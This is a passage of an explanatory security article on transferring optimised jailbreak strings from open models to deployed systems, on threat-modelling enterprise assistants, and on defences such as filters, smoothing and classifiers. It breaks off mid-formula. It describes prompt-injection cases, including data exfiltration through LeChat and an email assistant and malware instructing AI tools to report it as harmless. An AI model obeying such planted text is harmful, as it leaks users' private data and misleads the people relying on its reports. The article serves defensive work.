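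These figures don't translate directly into jailbreak rates. Sending an email is not a prohibited act, so to refuse, the agent has to notice whose instruction it is following, which is a different task from recognising a harmful request. The source model was far smaller than the targets. A larger open model might resemble them more, and its strings might transfer better, but Hofer and colleagues did not establish that.

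*JailBound* (2026) shows a similar order of targets for jailbreaks proper. Its prompts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. They transferred best to several open models, including Vicuna and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, and worst to closed systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google's Gemini models in between. The researchers say the gap may reflect either better safety training or safeguards around the hosted models, and that their experiments can't separate the two.

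Within Meta's Llama family, the average success rate was 50.2% on a model with 1 billion parameters, 26.1% with 3 billion, 41.2% with 8 billion and 24.0% with 11 billion, so size alone is a poor guide to exposure. *JailBound* also found that, of two kinds of prompt, the one fitted most aggressively to the source model transferred less well to every target listed, which again suggests overfitting.

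*SlotGCG* (2026), by contrast, reports effective transfer from Vicuna-7B to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at rates similar to or higher than those of 2023. If that result holds up, low transfer is specific to particular targets and methods, and a better search could raise transfer rates.

Most of these target models were already old when the studies appeared. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a generator of jailbreak strings, used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o as its closed models, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come out in 2025. There appears to be no published transfer test on the strongest models available in late 2026, so any rate quoted for them is an extrapolation.

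### Three kinds of company deployment

What this evidence means for a company depends mainly on how close its model is to one that an attacker can download.

A company that runs an unmodified open-weight model is the most exposed. The attacker can search on an identical copy, so the string doesn't have to transfer to another model. The relevant figures are therefore the success rates on source models, which averaged 82% for the best method in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues. The company's system prompt and documents will differ from those in the attacker's copy, but that may not help much. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised over several tasks also worked on new tasks, even in settings unlike those used in the search. Keeping the model's name secret adds only a little protection because so many companies choose from the same few models. Attacks can still fail, as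 the low success rates on Llama-2-13B-Chat show, but the attacker can discover those failures in private.

A company makes a fine-tuned derivative by training an open model further on its own data. An attacker can download the parent model but not the company's version, so a string made on the parent must still work after the extra training. The evidence on whether it does is limited and points both ways. Transfer between closely related models can be very high. Zou and colleagues found that strings made on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. Angell and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a lightly tuned model should still be very similar to its parent and inherit most of its weaknesses.

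Shared ancestry is not enough for strings to transfer, though. The version of Vicuna-7B that Meade and colleagues used and Llama-2-7B-Chat both derive from Meta's Llama 2, but strings found on one did not raise the attack success rate on the other. The cause was the later safety training. Vörös found that very few old strings still worked after he retrained two models so that refusal took a different internal form. His retraining and the fine-tuning in *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) were both deliberate defences, so neither result shows what happens when a company trains a model on its support tickets.

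Meade and colleagues found a serious risk in taking a raw model with no safety training and teaching it to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples, as some companies do. They trained the raw Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The result looked safe, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of plain requests across five collections. Another version, trained on a general instruction set with 2,000 safety examples added, gave harmful answers to 2.1%. But searches for jailbreak strings succeeded more often and in fewer steps on both models than on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Strings from other models also transferred more readily to several models fine-tuned this way. The fine-tuned models had learned to refuse plain requests without gaining Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance to strings, so a company that tested only plain requests would have missed the weakness.

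None of these experiments fine-tuned a chat model that already had thorough safety training, which is probably the most common case in business. Until someone measures this case, it is safer to assume that strings that work on the original model also work on the fine-tuned one. A company can easily test this, since it has both models.

On current evidence, a company that buys access to an unrelated closed model is in the best position. An attacker has no copy of the model to search for strings on and can't calculate how similar it is to an open one. Recent attack success rates are low against OpenAI and Anthropic systems and somewhat higher against Gemini models. The vendor can also change its model or filters after the attacker has prepared the strings. The attacker can find out which strings still work only by sending them to the company's product or the vendor's own service.

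### A hundred strings at 2% each

A low transfer rate per string does not by itself make a target safe, because strings are cheap. Suppose that an attacker has 100 strings and one prohibited request, and that each string has a 2% chance of working, which is about the most that Hofer and colleagues found for GPT-5. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

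On these assumptions, the attacker would have an even chance of success after 35 strings, so a target that resists 98% of strings will probably comply with an attacker who keeps trying.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose instead that every string works on the same 2% of requests and none works on the rest. Each string still has a 2% success rate, but an attacker with one request has a 2% chance however many strings they try. In an intermediate case, a fifth of requests are vulnerable, and each string independently works on a vulnerable request 10% of the time. The average is again 2%, and 100 strings give a chance of about 20%. The same published rate is therefore compatible with an 87%, a 20% or a 2% chance that at least one of the 100 strings works.

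On GPT-4, the strings in the 2023 results tended to fail on the same requests. Three of the four worked on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If their failures had been independent, at least one of the three would have worked on about 65%, but even with the fourth included, only 46.9% of requests succeeded. One reason for the overlap is that the joined string contained the others. On Claude 2, the best string worked on about seven of the 388 requests, and at least one of the four worked on about eight. On PaLM-2, the calculation assuming independence gives 63%, close to the observed 66%, perhaps because that model's answers varied from one attempt to the next.

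Strings can also differ more than requests do. If 2% of strings worked on every request and the rest on none, the average success rate would still be 2%, and an attacker trying strings at random from a very large supply would need about 50 attempts to find a good one. After that, the same string would work on every request on the first try, and the attacker could share it. The failures before the first success may then be a defender's only warning. The clustering that Ball and colleagues observed suggests that real strings lie somewhere between these cases.

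Offline search gives defenders the least warning when the target is a self-hosted open model, because an attacker can test strings on an identical model and never has to make a series of failed attempts on the target. It gives the most warning when the target is a closed model unrelated to the one used in the search. How well strings work on a dissimilar model is an unreliable guide to which will work on the target, so the attacker usually has to make many attempts that the vendor or the company can see.

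## What the threat model of a deployed system has to include

A threat model is a security team's account of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. A jailbreak string has no effect until it reaches the target model. According to the fourth premise, delivering it takes only the ability to add text to what the system reads. If so, the threat model has to include anyone who can email the company, as well as the far smaller number of people who can run a search for working strings.

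### Describing an attacker

A threat model for appended strings has to cover the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, skill, budget and visibility. A team can borrow categories for the first three from the taxonomy of attacks on AI published by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. NIST sorts goals into disrupting a service, making it work against its purpose, obtaining private information, and enabling misuse, which means getting output the system's owner has tried to prevent. Knowledge ranges from full, when the attacker has the model's weights, to almost none. Access can mean sending queries to the system, or changing a document or web page that the model will read.

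With offline search, an attacker may know everything about the source model and very little about the target, so the team should record the attacker's knowledge of each in the threat model. If the company runs an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker may know the target just as well as the source.

The threat model needs two entries for the attacker's skill, one for making an attack and one for using it. Budget covers money, time and the number of attempts the attacker can make. Visibility is what the defender could see before the first successful attack.

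The table compares four attackers. It leaves out goals, because any of the four could have any of them.

| | Manual jailbreaker | Online automated attacker | Offline string maker | User who copies a string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How chat models react to wording | The target's replies | Everything about a source model, perhaps little about the target | Where to find a string |
| Access to the target | Enters text, often over several turns | Enters text many times | None during the search | Enters text once or a few times |
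| Skill | Persuasion and patience | Setting up and instructing an attacking model | Running or adapting search software | Copying and pasting |
| Budget | Hours of their own time | Fees for the attacking model and access to the target | From minutes on one graphics processor to about $1,100 for the searches behind a generator | Almost nothing |
| What the defender can see beforehand | Failed attempts in readable language | Long runs of related queries | Nothing, unless the maker tests on the target | Nothing, unless the string is already public |

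Real attackers will not always fit one column. A string maker who starts testing on the target, for example, becomes an online attacker.

### The maker and the user

Someone who has made a universal string can share it with others, so people can attack a system without the skill to make an attack themselves. Sharing also lowers the cost per person. If 1,000 people split the $1,100 cost of a generator's searches and shared its output, each would pay $1.10.

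People already share handwritten jailbreaks, and an optimised string is just as easy to post. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry on jailbreaks, which MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Jailbreak* reproduces, notes that people often publish prompts known to work on various kinds of model.

The copier can't repair a string that stops working when a vendor changes its model or filters, so they have to wait for someone to make another. They also can't judge whether the string's source model resembles the target. They will probably try whatever strings they can find, and every failed attempt reaches the target.

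A sophisticated-looking string in a log doesn't mean that the sender is sophisticated, because someone else may have made it. Blocking the sender's account may stop a bored customer but leave the string's maker, who never had an account, free to supply more strings.

Sometimes the person who pastes the string doesn't know it is an attack. Bitdefender, a security company, describes a scenario from the 2024 Imprompter research in which an attacker offers people a prompt that will supposedly polish a CV or cover letter. The prompt looks like gibberish but encodes an instruction to collect the user's personal information and send it to the attacker. An employee could paste such a prompt into a company assistant in good faith. A threat model that lists only malicious users would omit this employee, whose login may give the attacker access to more than an outsider's would.

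### Where text can enter

Because models can't dependably tell instructions from data, any text that reaches them may act as an instruction, whichever way it came in. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data. In an enterprise system there are at least five ways in:

- The chat field. The user types the request and the string together, as in most of the published jailbreak tests. A public chatbot may not even require an account, while an internal assistant requires an employee's login.
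- An uploaded file. A job applicant or supplier writes the document and an employee uploads it. The outsider needs no login, but software usually extracts the text first and may drop or rearrange characters on which the string depends.
- An email. Anyone who knows the address can send one. The model reads it when an employee asks for a summary of the inbox, or automatically if the company has set it up to sort or answer mail.
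- A web page. The attacker can publish a page for an agent to find or, on some sites, leave a comment on someone else's.
- Tool output. An agent may query a customer database and get back a delivery note that an outsider typed into a form months ago. The text arrives from an internal system, so developers can easily forget that a stranger wrote it.

An attack can also stay in the system. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to OWASP's latest list of risks, points out that an injection saved to an assistant's long-term memory or document store can affect every later session that reads it. The person who triggers it may have had no contact with the attacker.

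The fourth premise is close to true for the chat field. A user who can type a prohibited request can paste a string after it, although they may still have to reword the request. The other four routes are harder for an outsider, who usually can't choose the text around the string and may never see the model's reply. The outsider also has to plant an instruction, because an employee who asks for a summary has not made a prohibited request for the string to unlock.

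A string made to weaken refusals may therefore be useless in an email, so the copier in the table is mainly a threat at the chat field. An outsider who wants to use the other routes needs a different kind of string, such as those Hofer and colleagues optimised to make planted instructions succeed, or a plain instruction that works without one.

### What a chatbot exposes and what an agent can do

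*Whispers in the Machine* (2024), a study of confidentiality in systems built on language models, notes that a prompt injection against an isolated chatbot usually causes only unwanted output for the user who started the exchange. Once developers connect the model to email, calendars or cloud storage, an attack through one connection can leak what the model reads through another. The study adapted 14 prompt injection and jailbreak attacks to test whether such agents would reveal a secret, and concluded that the risk comes from the design of the system as well as from the model.

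Willison reports a case from January 2026 in which a single untrusted email contained instructions for Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When the user made an ordinary request for a summary of recent mail, the assistant sent the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form, including financial, legal and medical information. The company treated the flaw as a high priority and fixed it.

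A jailbreak changes how the model responds, but it can't give the model permissions it doesn't have. Suppose an employee adds a jailbreak string to a request asking an HR assistant for a colleague's salary. If the assistant looks up records with the employee's own permissions, the string reveals nothing the employee couldn't already open. If it uses a shared account that can read every salary, and the only safeguard is an instruction to the model to keep them private, one working string can expose every salary.

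Excessive agency is OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency makes a successful jailbreak string more damaging, and it can also cause harm when the model misunderstands a request.

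### A prompt computed on open weights

The clearest case of a prompt computed offline working against a commercial product is from October 2024. In *Imprompter*, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a model's weights to compute prompts that made AI agents misuse their tools. The prompts also worked on agents already in public use, including Mistral's chat assistant, LeChat. The prompt made LeChat pick out personal information from the user's conversation and place it in a formatting command that sent it to the researchers' server. In a test of the whole attack, from prompt to received data, it succeeded nearly 80% of the time.

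Fu and colleagues also report reliable results on ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, and Meta's Llama, and they made versions of the attack that used images instead of text. These results support the first and third premises, since the attacker searched on a model's weights and the output worked on a product. They are weaker evidence about unrelated closed models, because the developers of all three targets publish the weights of some of their models, so an attacker could probably find a close relative of each target to search on.

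Imprompter also differs from a jailbreak in the strict sense. The user who pastes the prompt is the victim, and the prompt disguises the attacker's whole instruction. Few people would paste a prompt that openly told the assistant to send their personal details to a stranger. Optimisation can therefore be useful even when a model would obey the plain version, because it hides the instruction from the user.

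Mistral responded by restricting the images that LeChat could display through Markdown, a simple formatting language (Willison, 2024, *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*). To display an image from the web, a chat window has to contact the address where the image is stored, and that address can carry data. Restricting images blocks this route even if the model still obeys the prompt. Superhuman had a similar flaw because its software allowed images from a Google address that also accepted form submissions.

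The two cases suggest that the string was not the essential part of the attack. Superhuman's assistant leaked more sensitive material in response to what Willison calls a classic prompt injection. Both attacks needed a model that could read private data and would follow untrusted text, and a way to send the data out. Both flaws existed before anyone wrote a prompt to exploit them, so a threat model could have listed them.

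### Why attack a model when open ones are free

Someone who can run an open model can remove its refusals altogether. The ATLAS entry on jailbreaks describes several ways to do this, including further training and editing the weights directly, and notes that people share "uncensored" versions in public model registries. It seems pointless for them to spend hours looking for a string that might get the same answer from a company's chatbot.

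Attackers don't need to jailbreak a company's chatbot to get many kinds of prohibited text. They can get insults or a crude phishing email from an uncensored open model, with no account and no operator watching. A company whose chatbot runs on a modest model and has no private data should not expect determined attackers to want its text. Attackers have more reason to target a system that has something the open model lacks, and there are four main possibilities.

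One reason to jailbreak a deployed system is that its closed model may be able to do a harmful task that no open model can. This attacker wants the model and has no particular interest in the company that deployed it. They could go to the vendor directly, and would choose the company's product only if it were cheaper, more anonymous or less well guarded. A company that offers free public access to a powerful model should include this attacker in its threat model, and may also end up paying for the attacker's computation.

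No public model contains the company's contracts or customer records, or has the deployed system's permissions. An uncensored model on a laptop can write a convincing refund request, but it can't approve the refund. An attacker can use an open model to prepare, but still needs the target to reach the data or use the permissions. According to an ATLAS entry reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, organisations often train open-source models further on their own data, and an attacker who learns which model a company uses can build a more realistic stand-in to practise on.

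The threat model also has to include the company's name. A false statement about a product is worth little to an attacker when an anonymous model makes it, but it may mislead customers or embarrass the company if it comes from the official assistant. An attacker who only wants a screenshot of such a statement needs one successful jailbreak and no access to data. They could also fake the screenshot, so companies need records of what the assistant actually wrote.

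### What attackers have used so far

Optimised strings have appeared in research, but there seems to be no public report of anyone using one in a real attack on a company. The documented attacks involve simpler methods.

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* describes LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025. It sent requests to a model through the hosting service Hugging Face for commands that would gather information about the infected computer and its documents. The requests were ordinary sentences, encoded to avoid detection. They needed no jailbreak, because system administrators ask for similar commands all the time.

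Another piece of malware contained a plain-English instruction telling any AI tool that examined it to report the malware as harmless. When The Stack tried the instruction on consumer chatbots, ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar followed it, while Claude refused. The instruction consistently failed in production systems that had even basic checks. This was a real but weak attempt at prompt injection by a malware author, and it didn't use an optimised string.

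OWASP's 2026 list compared practitioners' votes with incident data for the first time. It used 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the votes counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, and it stayed first, though it would not have made the top ten based on the incidents alone.

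OWASP attributes the gap to teams fighting prompt injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier methods, or if companies didn't notice or report successful injections. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so a case where someone gets a prohibited answer by pasting a string into a chatbot is unlikely to appear in one. The ten categories also have no separate entry for optimised strings, so the ranking can't show how common they are.

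ATLAS now lets users filter techniques by maturity, according to CTID, MITRE's centre for research on defending against known threats. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS data, labels the jailbreak entry "demonstrated". That entry covers role-play and gradual persuasion as well as computed strings, so the label doesn't establish the maturity of computed strings on their own.

The lack of reported attacks using generated jailbreak strings is a reason to prioritize plain-language attacks. It is weaker evidence that attackers aren't using the strings, because incident reports often omit the exact prompt and the offline search for strings leaves nothing for investigators to find. Attackers could also switch to strings quickly if handwritten prompts stopped working, since the search software is already public.

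### Entries in ATLAS, the OWASP list and NIST's taxonomy

Security teams often have to file a threat under a standard heading, but ATLAS, OWASP and NIST classify jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. ATLAS has a separate entry for each. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か* (2025), a Japanese guide to the catalogue, gives the code for prompt injection. OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes input from a legitimate user, so it covers jailbreaks too. NIST classifies attacks by who supplies the text. It calls an attack by the system's main user a direct prompting attack, a category that includes jailbreaks. It calls an attack through outside content an indirect prompt injection.

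| What happens | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP list, 2026 | NIST taxonomy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user adds a string to their own prohibited request | AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak | LLM01, Prompt Injection | NISTAML.018, direct prompting attack; NISTAML.04, misuse enablement |
| An outsider plants a string and an instruction in content | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | LLM01, Prompt Injection | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection |
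| An attacker searches on an open model | AML.T0005, on proxy models, is the closest | None | Discussed under NISTAML.018 |
| The system reveals private data | LLM Data Leakage | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | NISTAML.03, privacy compromise |
| An agent takes an action the attacker chose | AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM03, Excessive Agency | NISTAML.02, integrity violation |

One attack can belong in several rows. Imprompter involved an open model, a planted instruction and a leak of private data. Mistral's fix falls under another OWASP entry, LLM10, Improper Output Handling, which in 2026 expressly covers software that automatically fetches outside resources mentioned in a model's answer. Because that entry is last on the list, a team that worked only on the top three risks could miss the fix that stopped this attack.

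NIST is the most explicit of the three about offline search. It states that universal triggers transfer to other models, and that open-weight models are therefore a feasible route to attacks on closed systems. It cites 2023 work by Zou and colleagues, but later tests found much less consistent transfer. NIST's statement is a good reason to include this route in a threat model, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

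The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has expanded the links between its list and other frameworks, including ATLAS. According to Invicti, the new appendix covers nine frameworks, including two NIST documents but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks. A team that reports under both the OWASP list and the NIST taxonomy will have to map one to the other itself. It should also record whether the person who submitted the string made it, copied it or pasted it unknowingly, because the codes in the table do not distinguish these cases.

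### A threat model for one assistant

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant on a closed commercial model. It chats with customers, answers their emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $50 without approval.

The person most likely to use a jailbreak string on a retailer's chatbot is a customer who found it online and wants a refund or an embarrassing screenshot. This customer has no special knowledge and almost no budget, but has unlimited access to the chat field. Strings made on open models rarely work on most recent closed ones, so the customer's first several attempts will probably fail, and the retailer can see those failures. Someone who writes a jailbreak by hand, such as a convincing story about a lost parcel, may do better.

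An outsider who emails the assistant may want other customers' addresses. They don't need a hidden way to get the data out, because the assistant replies to them. A successful injection could expose any customer's data if the assistant can look up every order, but it exposes much less if the software limits the assistant to orders linked to the sender's email address.

The person who generates jailbreak strings offline may never contact the retailer. If the retailer moves its assistant to an unmodified open-weight model to save money, that person can test strings on an identical copy and share only the ones that work. A customer who copies one may then succeed on the first attempt, even though the customer, the chat field and the refund tool haven't changed.

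NIST and OWASP advise designing systems on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's own defences. The retailer can estimate the possible damage without knowing any string's success rate. If the assistant can handle 400 conversations an hour and make one $50 refund in each, a string that always worked could cost at most $20,000 an hour in refunds. That figure doesn't include the harm from leaked addresses, which the retailer can't recover as it might a refund.

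## Filters and other defences against the string itself

The retailer can limit the damage a jailbroken assistant does, but it would also like to stop the string from working. Preference training makes some models harder to jailbreak. A company that buys access to a finished model can't redo that training, but it can add checks around the model. Each check relies on some property of the attack, such as containing a known string or producing an answer with prohibited material. The check misses attacks that lack the property and raises false alarms on ordinary text that has it.

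### Lists of known strings

A blocklist compares incoming text with strings that people have already published or caught. The comparison takes almost no computing time, and it causes almost no false alarms because nobody types a long jumble of word fragments by accident. Even a large blocklist takes little storage. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) merged several research collections into 419,429 distinct strings, which would fit in about 40 megabytes at roughly 100 characters each.

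The weakness is that a defender can't list strings as fast as a generator like the one Liao and Sun built can make them.

But a blocklist may be enough to stop someone who merely copied a string, because they can't replace it. It works better the sooner the defender adds a string after it becomes public. A match is also unusually strong evidence that the text is an attack, although the sender may not know that it is one.

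### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter looks for improbable text, so it can catch a string that nobody has seen before. For a text with tokens w₁, …, wₙ, a language model computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)])

Text with a perplexity of 50 is as improbable, per token, as a series of random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

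Because perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a message, ordinary text around a string can hide it. If a message has 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30 and a 20-token string with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 96. Defenders therefore also compute perplexity over short stretches, called windows, and act on the highest value.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that both versions of the perplexity filter caught every string their optimiser had produced. Both also let through all the harmful requests without a string, because perplexity measures how unusual a text is, not whether the request is harmful. The filter also flagged about one in ten everyday instructions.

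Other teams had the same problem with false alarms. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity. When the Gemini team tested the filter on planted instructions, it worked extremely well on unreadable ones but poorly on readable ones. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), perplexity varied so much between ordinary examples that any threshold would have caused many false alarms or many misses. The BEAST attack raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples. The paper concludes that perplexity filtering may help alongside other defences but is "not a practical defense to use on its own".

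Boreiko and colleagues used a simpler measure in their comparison of attacks. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a token from counts of short sequences in a large body of text. With pairs of tokens, the estimate is

p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) = (number of times wᵢ₋₁ is followed by wᵢ) / (number of times wᵢ₋₁ occurs)

These probabilities go into the same perplexity formula. The result doesn't depend on the model under attack, and anyone can look up which sequence made a text improbable. Boreiko and colleagues set a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passes and counted only attacks that stayed below it. Their test uses perplexity to limit the attacker rather than to detect attacks, so it measures how well an attack can do with text that ordinary users might plausibly send.

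The 99.9% pass rate applies only to text like the sample used to set the threshold. The n-gram filter rejects much plain text in Finnish, French and German, probably because ordinary phrases in those languages are rare in its counts. Boreiko and colleagues also tried a windowed filter based on the perplexity that Llama-2-7B itself assigns. They had to set its threshold at 5,000 to pass 99.9% of ordinary text, which means that even normal messages contain some very improbable stretches. They found no reason to prefer this filter to the n-gram version.

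A perplexity filter is a reasonable check on a chat field where nearly everyone writes plain English. It suits a support inbox less well, because it may flag messages that contain order numbers or tracking links, or that are written in German.

### Random changes to the input

An optimised string depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so small changes can stop it from working. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly altering 10% of a string's characters could cut its success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2. This also helps blocklists, because someone who edits a copied string to avoid an exact match may disable it.

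SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and software checks which answers are jailbroken. The user then receives one of the answers that agree with the majority. If each altered copy has a probability α of not producing a jailbreak, and there are N copies with N odd, the defence succeeds with probability

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = (N + 1)/2 to N

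Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single altered copy. With α = 0.4, it succeeds about 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy. Voting helps only when the attack fails on most altered copies, so it usually doesn't help against a persuasive paragraph, which still works after a few typing errors.

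Later measurements by Du and colleagues fit this pattern. They tested twelve existing defences against five attacks on three open models, with 100 harmful requests for each combination. On Vicuna-13B, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' gradient search from 71% to 2%. It cut the rate for AutoDAN, which generates prompts with a genetic algorithm, only from 49% to 46%.

The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer every copy, and in the same tests it added an average of about 39 seconds per request. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) warns that changing characters can also leave a model unable to understand an ordinary request, and proposes changes that keep the meaning. If the retailer's software changed each character with a probability of 10%, an eight-character order number would stay intact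 only 43% of the time. The retailer would also have to stop an assistant with tools from issuing a refund for every altered copy.

### Filters that remove the string

Erase-and-check, a method by Kumar and others that Khachaturov and Mullins describe, deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains. If the text an attacker added is no longer than the longest deletion, one deletion leaves exactly the original request. The method then guarantees detection if the classifier recognises that request as harmful on its own.

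That guarantee requires many checks. A string of at most 20 tokens requires 20 deletions if it always comes at the end of the prompt, but 1,810 if it can be a block anywhere in a 100-token prompt. Each extra check also adds a chance of wrongly flagging an innocent message.

Khachaturov and Mullins built a filter that needs much less computing power. One small model splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, and another labels each segment as ordinary or as part of a jailbreak string. The software then either deletes the suspicious segments or raises a warning. The two models together need 1.7 gigabytes of graphics memory and add little delay.

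Each test of the filter used 20 strings per request and counted the request as jailbroken if any of them worked. With the filter, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 81% to 1.8% for one family of generators and from 93% to 4% for a newer one. On GPT-4 it fell from 18.4% to 3.9%. On GPT-3.5 it fell from 92.1% to only 16.9%, despite the claim in the paper's abstract of a reduction to below 4%. In one failure, the filter removed most of a string but left two ordinary words that were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

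The test is also easier for the filter than real use would be. The training strings came from the same families of generators as the test strings, so the results are little evidence of how well the filter handles strings from a different search. The filter also works only if the model refuses the request once the string is gone. Khachaturov and Mullins left Vicuna out because it answered 53.5% of the harmful requests with no string.

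Most losses on ordinary tasks were around one percentage point or less, but they reached 3 to 5 points on two tests of common-sense reasoning. A company that uses such a filter should probably choose the warning over silent deletion, because after a silent deletion the assistant may answer a question the customer didn't ask and nobody will know why.

### Classifiers that judge the request or the answer

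A safety classifier checks for prohibited content instead of odd text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a pair that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and prohibited ones, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample requests and answers for each subject, and software translated and reworded them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. The team trained one classifier on the inputs and the other on the outputs.

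After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

The output classifier never receives the string, so any two strings that lead to the same answer get the same score. An attacker can vary the string almost endlessly, but the answer still has to contain the information they want. If a generator makes 20,000 new strings, an input filter has to detect 20,000 new inputs, while the output classifier only has to detect the same few kinds of answer as before.

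An output classifier can still fail if the answer looks harmless without the conversation that produced it. It also does little about harmful actions, because a $50 refund looks the same whether the customer was owed it or jailbroke the assistant to get it. The retailer could use an output classifier to catch an embarrassing statement or a stranger's address, but it would have to check a refund against the order.

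In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. They added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic refused and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues also report that outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of traffic and would have been unusable as a product. During those tests, an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer, so a company needs to test the whole installation as well as the classifier.

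*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with a system that evaluates the answer together with the conversation. This successor costs less to run and interferes less with ordinary use. Reading the conversation gives it context but also exposes it to the jailbreak string, so it isn't strictly independent of the string as an output-only classifier is.

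The new system works in two steps. A probe, little more than a weighted sum of the model's own activations, checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the two scores together decide the outcome. In an example with an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It needed 3.5% as much extra computation as the previous generation. If that generation still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new system adds less than 1%.

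Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the main results don't show how well it stops optimised strings in particular.

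Most companies can't copy this system directly because a probe needs the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't get. They can add a separate classifier, but which one they choose matters a great deal, as the comparison by Du and colleagues shows. The table gives averages over the five attacks and three models in that comparison.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Added delay | Added memory |
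|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | – | – |
| Perplexity filter | 36% | 0.09 seconds | 13.1 GB |
| SmoothLLM | 23% | 38.8 seconds | 2.2 GB |
| Llama Guard on inputs | 26% | 0.4 seconds | 15.2 GB |
| Llama Guard on outputs | 25% | 0.4 seconds | 14.4 GB |
| WildGuard on inputs | under 1% | 2.3 seconds | 28.9 GB |
| WildGuard on outputs | 1% | 2.2 seconds | 29.0 GB |

Llama Guard missed about half of the successful attacks, while WildGuard, also a safety classifier, missed almost none. WildGuard did well even on inputs, perhaps because the harmful request is still readable when a string follows it. The perplexity filter's effect depended on the attack, which its average doesn't show. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it cut the gradient search's success rate from 28% to 4% but had no effect on AutoDAN. The comparison doesn't cover false alarms, so a defence could score well partly by blocking harmless requests.

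### Training the source model to spoil the search

The defences described so far all act when the string arrives. TrapSuffix, which Du and colleagues published in February 2026, acts during the offline search by changing the model the attacker uses to find strings.

The defender picks 100 rare pieces of text as traps. Further training then makes strings that contain a trap look promising to search software. Using the earlier notation, let s be a random string, s′ the same string with a trap swapped in, and L the loss that an attacker tries to lower. One part of the training reduces

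max(0, L(s′; r) − L(s; r) + γ)

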